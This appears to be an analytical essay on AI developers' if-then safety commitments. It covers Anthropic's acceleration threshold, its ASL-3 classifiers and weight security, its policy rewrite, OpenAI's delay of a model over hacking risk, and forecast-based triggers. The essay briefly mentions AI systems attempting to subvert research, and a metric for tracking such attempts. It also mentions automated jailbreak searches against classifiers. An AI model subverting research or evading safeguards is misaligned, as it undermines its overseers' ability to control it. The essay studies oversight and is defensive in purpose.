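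According to the filing, this might be necessary because, as Claude takes over more of the work, Anthropic could lose sight of processes that people then find difficult to understand or control. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have acquired harmful goals. Its established bug-bounty programmes reward people for reporting jailbreaks of its product safeguards, and it aims to find more of these internally than all the participants combined.

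None of the plans Zinner describes is a pause, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by November 12. The acceleration threshold therefore worked more like an official warning than the halts in the first if-then commitments. In September, two months before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

Outsiders did learn something valuable from the episode, though mainly from METR. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason they shortened their forecasts, which they used to argue for an industry-wide pause. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators regular access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that these evaluators track how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee those systems and how the company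 allocates its computing power. The last measurement would cover the same subject as the check that Anthropic dropped during METR's visit.

The determination did not automatically affect Anthropic's other thresholds, where a faster pace matters most. Anthropic also could not simply shorten a testing interval or widen a margin to match the new pace, because its July 2026 policy had no figure for either.

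## Whether safeguards can be ready in time

A trigger that fires on time is useful only if the response follows quickly enough. After a worrying test result, the developer has to determine whether its model has crossed the threshold, decide what to do and build the safeguards. If rivals will soon have similar models, other companies and governments have to act too.

| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
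| Establish whether a model is over the threshold | Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | No clear answer after 9 months |
| Establish whether a model is over the threshold | GPT-6 Astra, hacking | 25 days |
| Decide | OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra | A few days |
| Decide | Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research | About 3 months |
| Build safeguards | Anthropic's biological safeguards, from published plans to use | 7 months |
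| Build safeguards | OpenAI's, from the pause on Astra to its release | 27 days |
| Build safeguards | Security against the most capable states | Not possible for a company alone |
| Get others to act | US federal government | Little progress after 2.5 years |

### The safeguards of May 2025

The best-documented case of building safeguards is Anthropic's work against biological weapons, a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic published non-binding plans for these protections in October 2024 and activated them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 20 months after its first policy. The work took longer than the 7 months between the plans and activation, because teams were already building some of the safeguards when the plans came out.

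Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the classifiers work. Anthropic sorted possible uses of its models into prohibited, borderline and harmless, generated artificial examples of each, and trained separate models to tell them apart. These classifiers check users' messages and the main model's answers in real time, and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Slower programs look for anything the classifiers missed, and Anthropic aims to fix newly discovered jailbreaks within days or weeks.

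Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One requires two people to authorise access. Another, still preliminary at the time, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up 1 terabyte and the limit were 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 12 days to copy them, which would give staff time to notice.

Anthropic met its deadline because it started early. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was below the threshold but had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic then decided to protect its next leading model whether or not tests showed a need. If it had waited for Opus 4's results and then spent seven months building safeguards, it would have had to hold the model back until December.

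### When tests can't settle the question

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that Opus 4 needed them. It explained that determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes longer as the model approaches it. The timing condition treats the time needed to test and decide as fixed, but that time grows when the developer has the least time left.

Nine months later, Anthropic still had no clear answer. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a large wet-lab trial to test whether a model helps people with real laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

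If a trial takes six months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leading models' horizons will have grown about threefold before anyone sees the results. The trial can still be useful if it finds danger, because newer models are probably at least as dangerous, but a reassuring result applies only to the model that was tested.

A developer that activates safeguards as a precaution, before it is sure they are needed, protects its models sooner but has less proof to persuade others, such as a sceptical government. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would create agreement about the danger and lead other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case.

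Anthropic counts rules that require safety frameworks, such as California's, as a success of its policy. But it found in February 2026 that safety had made little progress against concerns about competitiveness and growth at the US federal level. The time needed to get others to act is therefore the hardest part of the delay to estimate, and a developer has little control over it.

### Safeguards that no company can build alone

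ASL-3 security is meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. States would also have reason to steal stronger models. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

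Lower levels can also be a heavy burden for a small company. Painter notes that some developers reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. One such developer told him that meeting the security requirements might mean moving its whole team off other work and onto security.

In 2026 Anthropic began investigating what extreme security would involve. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted it could move to isolated networks within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might already exist. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on the physical security those environments would need.

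A wider safety margin is not a solution when lead times are this long. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer that needs two years to build its safeguards would need a margin of about 100-fold, even with no delay for testing, and a margin that wide would cause constant false alarms.

### Halting until the safeguards are ready

Supporters of if-then commitments can reply that speed doesn't matter in principle if the developer halts until its safeguards are ready. The length of the halt is

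halt = safeguard lead time − work done before the trigger − warning time left

or zero if the result is negative. With a six-month lead time, no preparation and no warning left, the halt lasts six months. Five months of useful preparation would shorten it to one. If nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the halt has no foreseeable end.

The argument is sound for dangers from the developer's own models, provided that the developer has noticed those dangers and secured its existing model. It also depends on the developer accepting the cost. OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence that a developer may accept it for a few weeks.

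OpenAI acted because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because of much the same kind of doubt. Li (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* that OpenAI's doubt arose from tests over the previous few days. Li called the slowdown one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. OpenAI also delayed Astra's wider release, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

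The delay lasted 27 days. OpenAI restricted the model on release, although Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, presents the release as going ahead despite the company's own warnings. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that the released version was for defensive uses only, and that OpenAI would open the model's advanced hacking functions in stages through Daybreak, a programme for defenders.

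Restricting a release in this way shortens the lead time, because the safeguards don't have to be good enough for every user and every function at once. OpenAI had also been working with High-rated models since February, so it had earlier work to build on. This case is therefore not evidence that a company can build safeguards for a Critical model in four weeks.

*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1, later in September. Companies will evidently delay a product when they expect to solve the problem soon. Security against states is a much harder test of that willingness, because a company that halted until it had such security might have to wait for years.

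### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, before reaching the levels that required security against states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapons, for example, the industry recommendation would probably mean security at about SL4, RAND's second-highest level. Anthropic promises only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps this separation.

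Anthropic said it made the change because ambiguous tests had weakened the public case for action, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the highest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone. It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress:

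- If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are as good as theirs.

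These promises are narrow. The first can hardly support a pause of years when rivals are only months behind, and a single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but any company is free to do that, and outsiders can't tell from it when to expect a pause.

The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how the promise's escape clause widened. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

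### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky, who had helped develop the original idea, led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee. He says he never meant these policies to make one careful company stop while others carried on. He thinks their main value is the pressure they put on a company to build safeguards, which works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. ASL-3's protection against jailbreaks was such a goal, and it got many departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise have neglected. Security against state attackers within a couple of years was not achievable without a pause that might last years.

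Karnofsky also argues that the threat of a halt distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would badly damage the company, its staff were under pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they reached unreasonable conclusions, but he felt the pressure himself. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone while the evidence was ambiguous, others would see it as raising a false alarm and its rivals would benefit.

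The point about distorted judgement is his strongest, because ambiguous tests leave so much room for interpretation. A more burdensome response can therefore also slow detection. But Anthropic could have addressed this without removing the halt by letting independent evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, although it would still have had to accept the consequences of their decision.

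Critics say Anthropic weakened a commitment when it was close to taking effect, and the dates support them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, its new policy no longer included that threshold. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on those risks voluntarily, so it was not avoiding all of the work, but it had removed the obligation.

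In 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made a similar complaint, accusing the company of changing an earlier commitment around the time it activated ASL-3. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it called the activation precautionary and had never determined that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Precaution can therefore create a loophole if other duties begin only when a developer formally finds that a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer can add the safeguards and put off those duties indefinitely. All of a commitment's duties should begin when the developer can no longer rule out the danger.

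In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but "They decide what is a good argument." He sympathised with a company that didn't yet know all of its red lines, but thought it was a bad sign if it couldn't state any.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive after studying the details. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option to a promise the company would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that a pause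 would have been a credible signal of danger, and worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic behaved well, but they disagree less about whether it would have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Painter predicted in early 2025 that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines once a rival did. A halt is therefore a believable fallback when safeguards are weeks away, but no company has shown that it would wait for safeguards that might take years, and the one that had promised to wait has withdrawn its promise.

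### Preparing before any trigger

The alternative is to start work on the safeguards before anyone knows whether a model needs them. Precautionary activation is one way to do this. It has drawbacks even if the danger turns out to be real. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests and use extra computing power, though the company expected only a moderate increase. The work also takes staff away from other protections. Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved so much of Anthropic's effort, and worries that the focus on protecting weights took effort away from ordinary security.

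Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that Opus 4 didn't need them. This makes precaution less burdensome, since unneeded safeguards don't have to be permanent, though much of the money and effort spent on them would still be lost.

A public roadmap extends the idea to safeguards that are further off. Since February 2026, Anthropic (2026) has published a list of goals with target dates, which it aims to meet but does not promise to. The table shows how several of these goals had turned out by October 19.

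| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Met |
| List what extreme security would need | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then broadly met |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Broadly met |
| Systematic checks that models follow Anthropic's principles | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
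| Internal search for jailbreaks that outperforms the bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Central records of all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | Still open |
| Broad improvements to security | July 1, 2027 | Still open |

This is a fairly good record, and publishing the changes lets outsiders follow them. Anthropic had sensible reasons for some of these changes. It postponed the study of extreme security to speed up its broader improvements, and it stopped one routine check of training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. But the company chooses the goals, judges whether it has met them and can retire them, which Williams and Freund call grading its own homework.

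The search for jailbreaks gives some reason to expect that safeguards will take less time to prepare as AI improves. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bug bounties had taken weeks to months.

Other work won't speed up as much. Suppose a six-month lead time consists of four months of programming and testing, which AI can do twice as fast, and two months of construction, negotiation and staff training, which it can't speed up. The total falls to four months, not the three it would take if AI doubled the speed of all the work. In the faster worked example, the developer would then need 11 months but would still have only seven months of warning.

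Anthropic has little time to put its safeguards in place. The company considers it plausible that its AI will automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and in November it declared that its acceleration threshold had been met. It aims to have central development records, part of its planned response, in place 52 days after that declaration. The target for the broad security improvements is almost eight months after the declaration, and effective compute would grow about 16-fold in that time at double the normal pace. Anthropic also plans to publish policy options for governments on the pace of AI development, or explain why it has not, by January 15, 2027, but governments would still have to adopt them.

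Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. This would be a valuable addition because a company can keep such a promise without knowing when its models will reach a capability threshold or pausing while its rivals continue, and because outsiders can check spending more easily than they can judge whether a model is dangerous.

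## Triggers based on forecasts and leading indicators

A minimum budget for safeguards would keep some preparation going, but a developer still has to decide when to begin the more expensive work. Under a forecast-based trigger, the developer begins that work when forecasters expect a dangerous capability soon, before any model has shown it.

### How the rule works

The developer estimates when a model will cross a threshold and how uncertain that date is. It acts once the chance of a crossing within the safeguard lead time exceeds a set level. If the date follows a normal distribution with a mean μ months away and a standard deviation of σ months, and the safeguards take L months, then

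chance of being too late = Φ((L − μ) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose forecasters expect a model to cross the capability threshold in 12 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and the safeguards need 6 months of work. Even if work starts today, the chance that the safeguards will be late is Φ(−1.5), or about 7%. A developer that starts work when this chance reaches 5% would therefore start now, while one that waits for it to reach 50% would start when the expected crossing is 6 months away.

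The table shows how far away the expected crossing is when each rule fires, for safeguards that take 6 months.

| Level that fires the rule | Standard deviation of 4 months | Standard deviation of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.3 months | 24.6 months |
| 5% | 12.6 months | 19.2 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 12.7 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 6 months |

If a rule's probability threshold is below 50%, a developer that is less sure of the date has to start earlier. This is the right response to uncertainty. A fixed safety margin stays the same however unsure the developer is, and a 50% threshold makes no allowance for uncertainty.

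One way to choose the level is to compare losses. If preparing unnecessarily causes a loss of C and being unprepared causes a loss of H, preparing is worthwhile once the chance of the danger exceeds C / H. A 5% threshold suits a danger for which being unprepared is 20 times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings for tipping events, argues more generally that a warning's value depends on the available decisions and their consequences as well as on the forecaster's skill.

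The lead time should include every delay before the safeguards take effect. If forecasters update their estimate monthly and the company takes another month to decide, the developer in the example needs 8 months, and its chance of being late rises to 16%. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most of the safety practices needed for automated AI research require more than two years of preparation. If the crossing is 12 months away, work on those practices should have begun more than a year ago.

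### Trends and scaling laws

The simplest forecast extends a trend. Suppose a threshold corresponds to eight times the longest time horizon of any current model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model should reach it in 10.8 months. But a twofold error in the estimate of the current horizon moves that date by 3.6 months, almost as much as the 4-month standard deviation in the example.

Little public data is available for such forecasts. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven of 62 sampled AI systems. Nineteen of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. Developers know how much compute they used, so these gaps mainly limit outsiders.

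A new version of a test can also change the forecast. Using seven of the systems that METR had measured with both its old and new tasks, Costa found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A threshold set in hours of task length would therefore need converting after such a revision, but seven systems are too few for a precise conversion.

Capability indices let forecasters extend a trend after any one benchmark stops being useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) projected its index three years ahead and expected an improvement about twice as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The paper called this forecast naive, since AI might speed up its own development. Forecasters also have to link a general index to a particular danger before they can use it to predict when a threshold will be crossed.

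Forecasts based on scaling laws use more information about the next model. A developer trains a series of smaller models, measures how performance improves with compute, and extrapolates to the model it plans to build. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy on METR's website, has developers use scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take their models over the policy's thresholds. Developers usually plan training runs in advance, so they can estimate when they will reach that amount of compute.

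The method works much better for a model's error at predicting text than for its score on a particular task. Lourie and colleagues found that simple trends usually fail to predict task scores, partly because researchers assume a single shape for the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trained a neural network on the records of many open models to predict how a score would develop. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. That improvement, averaged over ordinary tasks, doesn't establish that the network would predict a sudden gain on a dangerous one.

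Training on the target tasks can make scores look more predictable than they otherwise would, according to earlier work cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). A forecaster who compares many companies' models might therefore be predicting how much developers will train for a benchmark.

### Easier tests and previews

A dangerous task usually requires several lesser skills, and models may acquire some of them much earlier than others. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes mapping these skills from basic to advanced and using them as finer-grained triggers. It counts only skills that the task would be impossible without. Developers would report each skill to government AI institutes as soon as they found it in a model, before release.

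A precursor gives useful warning only if forecasters know roughly how long after it the capability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) measured this delay in small language models. The researchers knew which internal mechanism a certain ability depended on and watched for it during training. If the mechanism appeared at time t, the ability appeared at about 1.19t. For example, if the mechanism appeared on day 50, the ability would follow nine or ten days later.

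That would be enough time to stop a training run or restrict access to the weights, but far too little to build safeguards. The method raised no false alarms in 33 cases built to provoke them, but with so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 9%. The paper doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models. Researchers would first have to identify the mechanism behind a skill such as breaking into networks.

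Testers can also look for progress on tasks that a model can't yet complete. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) ran models once over records of experts' solutions and used the models' responses to predict which would do best on new tasks. This takes little compute and might reveal improvement while every model still scores zero. But it ranks models against each other, so testers would still have to work out how far the best one is from the threshold.

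A preview instead gives a current model help that later models may not need. The developer might fine-tune it on expert solutions or write software for the particular task. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for models with a simple setup and models with the best publicly known setup. They expected the better setup to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, 22 months before the simple one. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the forecast gap was 6 months.

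Those gaps suggest how much notice a preview might give, and how much that notice could vary by subject. But if attackers can provide the same help, the dangerous capability has already arrived and the preview gives no notice. Testing small versions of a planned model avoids this problem because they are weaker than current models, but it reveals little about a skill that appears only at a larger scale.

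### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Forecasts and easy tests both need a definite event to predict. "Meaningful help with a biological weapon" is too vague, because two forecasters could see the same model and disagree about whether it gave such help. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each dangerous capability, or tripwire, with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run within about a year and use for a decision.

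| Tripwire | Limit evaluation |
|---|---|
| Guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon | Novices use the model to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that are equally difficult |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | People with the skills of that state's staff use the model to attack consenting organisations |
| Finding valuable software flaws far faster | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and testers measure how much more they find |
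| Making professional persuasion far cheaper | Experts design an AI campaign, and a randomised trial compares its cost per changed vote with that of older methods |

Developers can use tests that are easier to run to decide when a limit evaluation is needed. If one of these tests covers something that the limit evaluation requires, a model that fails the test should also fail the evaluation. Once models pass the easier tests, the developer runs the limit evaluation. A model that passes it might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but no practical test could reduce that uncertainty further. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

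Limit evaluations are slow, so a forecast helps a developer decide when to begin one. Suppose a laboratory trial takes 6 months and the developer in the example waits for the result before building its safeguards. It then needs 12 months in total, and its chance of being late is 50%. If it builds the safeguards during the trial, the chance remains 7%.

Karnofsky reserves tripwires for threats that could cause very great damage and would require difficult safeguards. He looks for a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. If a quick, cheap measure would remove a risk, developers should adopt it as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible.

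### Measuring the automation of AI research

Some of the earliest signs of automated AI research appear inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics covering how much research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how well people oversee the work. The table shows seven of them.

| Metric | What a rise or shift could mean | What it requires |
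|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI could take over more of the work | Better tests of skills other than programming |
| AI-only teams compared with human and mixed teams | People add less to the research | Expensive experiments |
| How researchers spend their time | AI has changed daily work | Tracking software and privacy rules |
| How the company divides its computing power | AI systems are doing more of the research | A way to classify each use |
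| Computing as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | A simple calculation |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | AI has more autonomy and needs more oversight | A regularly updated list |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | The need for oversight is growing | A definition and a way to detect them |

Test scores are a leading indicator of automation because they rise before a company hands work to AI. The other measures track automation as it happens, which avoids the delay Anthropic had in 2026 with benchmarks of finished models.

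No single metric is enough to identify automation. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research computing and $2 billion on staff, so computing is 75% of the total. If its computing budget doubles, the share rises to 86%, but the cause might be one larger training run. Automation would be a more likely explanation if the company also shifted computing power towards AI agents working inside it.

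Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. A forecast-based trigger needs that comparison because faster capabilities research means the threshold will be crossed sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to prepare safeguards. Surveys and tests comparing the two kinds of research could reveal a difference early.

Companies may not want to publish some of these figures. The paper suggests reporting them confidentially to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. These totals would help governments prepare, but they could hide an acceleration at one company, so a trigger for individual developers would need each company's own figures.

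### How past forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on 38 past models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted scores in the second. They then fitted it to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The better methods worked in two steps:

general ability = c × release date + d

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × general ability + b))

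where a, b, c and d are numbers fitted to past models. The researchers measured general ability either by Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or by PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores on other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

| Measure of general ability | Predicting from training compute | Predicting from release date |
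|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The real forecasts used release dates and Elo because both were public for nearly all leading models. If scores on a benchmark rise by 2 points a month, that method's error of 9.5 points amounts to almost five months. Some of the periods used to test the method were only two months long, so errors at longer range are probably larger. A 4-month standard deviation for an event a year away is therefore optimistic.

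In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that the best AI agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 93.9%. The forecast was impressively close, but partly by luck, since Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend on this benchmark and many of the problems were faulty. A forecast can predict benchmark scores accurately and still be a poor guide to the underlying skill.

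Their least certain forecast was for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They expected a model to match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A 5% rule depends on the early end of such an interval. A developer that planned around the central date would have expected to have 22 months, despite a small chance of having only six.

People's forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions made by 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in a 2022 tournament. AI did better than they expected on all four benchmarks the institute highlights.

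| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been dangerous capabilities, a 50% rule would have missed all four using either group's forecasts. A 5% rule would have caught all four using the experts' forecasts and three using the superforecasters'. A low threshold can therefore make up for mediocre forecasts. But because all four events happened, they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the 5% rule would have caused.

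Forecasts made closer to the event were not always better. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

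The experts' median forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. METR's estimate at the time was 131 days, although that was for 50% reliability, and extending that rate to the end of the year would have given almost 6 hours. The panel would have done better by following the recent trend. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median forecast beat simple trend extrapolation either, though the median was much more accurate than a typical individual.

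The largest miss concerned biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median forecast was after 2030, but models matched the team within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* identifies one of these models as OpenAI's o3. A developer that relied only on the median forecast would have expected this capability years too late, so forecast-based triggers cannot replace testing each new model.

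Some forecasts have been good. Clymer and colleagues projected in April 2025 that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027, and recent models were reported to do so by November 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey recruited respondents mostly through an AI newsletter and social media, and they tended to expect advanced AI fairly soon. Their success may reflect that outlook as much as forecasting skill.

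Ajeya Cotra's forecasts have missed in both directions. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high. In January 2026 she predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) says that by February she thought this was much too low and had raised her guess to over 100 hours. The week-long tasks reported in November are close to her original 80th percentile, so her first range was more accurate than she came to believe, although measurements at that length are rough.

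### Forecasts as a trigger for regulators

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes forecasting with AI models run by a government or an independent agency. These models would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the chance of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company went ahead with its plans. If the estimate exceeded a set threshold, regulators would pause further development.

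The condition "if the company went ahead" is needed because a pause itself makes a disaster less likely. A forecast without this condition would fall as soon as the pause began and seem to justify ending it. Under Abaluck's rule, the pause ends only when the forecast risk of resuming work falls and stays low for a fixed period.

Each forecast would be as precise as a prediction market contract. In his example, a company releases a future model before a certain date without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecast is the chance that, within a year of that date, access to the model contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people.

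Nobody can check a disaster forecast in time. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%, fifty years without a disaster would favour the second forecaster by odds of only about 1.6 to 1. Abaluck therefore proposes first testing the forecasters on frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, which would establish whether inside information helps. A trigger based on capability forecasts, which people can score within months, would still be safer than one based on disaster forecasts.

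AI forecasters also need to improve. Abaluck finds the best models about as accurate as the median public participant in forecasting studies, but worse than superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professionals still beat individual AI forecasters as of May. Until the models catch up, Abaluck would supplement them with less frequent human forecasts. He mostly leaves open what probability would trigger a pause, though he considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable.

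### When the trend breaks

Forecasts are least reliable when a trend breaks, which is when a developer most needs the warning. If progress is steady, regular tests with a good margin already give notice. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their methods almost entirely to models from before reasoning models became common, and warned that the new approach might lead to faster progress than they forecast.

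A developer can allow for breaks of a kind it has seen before. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Suppose there is a 20% chance that another such jump will bring the crossing in the example forward by five months. The chance of being too late is then

0.8 × Φ(−1.5) + 0.2 × Φ(−0.25) ≈ 13%

With this allowance, a 5% rule triggers when the expected crossing is 14.6 months away instead of 12.6. Starting two months earlier is a small burden for protection against a jump as large as the biggest one Anthropic measured in 2026. The allowance doesn't protect against an unprecedented break from the trend, and if a forecaster gives such a break a 5% chance within the lead time, the rule will stay triggered permanently. That may be right for a sufficiently serious danger, but then the developer is preparing in advance regardless of the forecast, which adds little.

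Using several indicators also helps if they don't share the same errors. If two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 4 months, their average has a standard deviation of 2.8 months when their errors are independent, but 3.8 months when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Many AI forecasts share errors because METR's time-horizon measurements supplied 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's sample. A company's internal research metrics would probably add more than another curve fitted to the same tests.

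### False alarms and disputed numbers

If forecasts are accurate, 19 out of 20 alarms at the 5% level will come earlier than necessary, though the capability will still arrive after most of them. In the worked example, a developer with a 5% rule has its safeguards ready an average of 6.6 months before the crossing. The drawback is whatever the developer loses by having them early.

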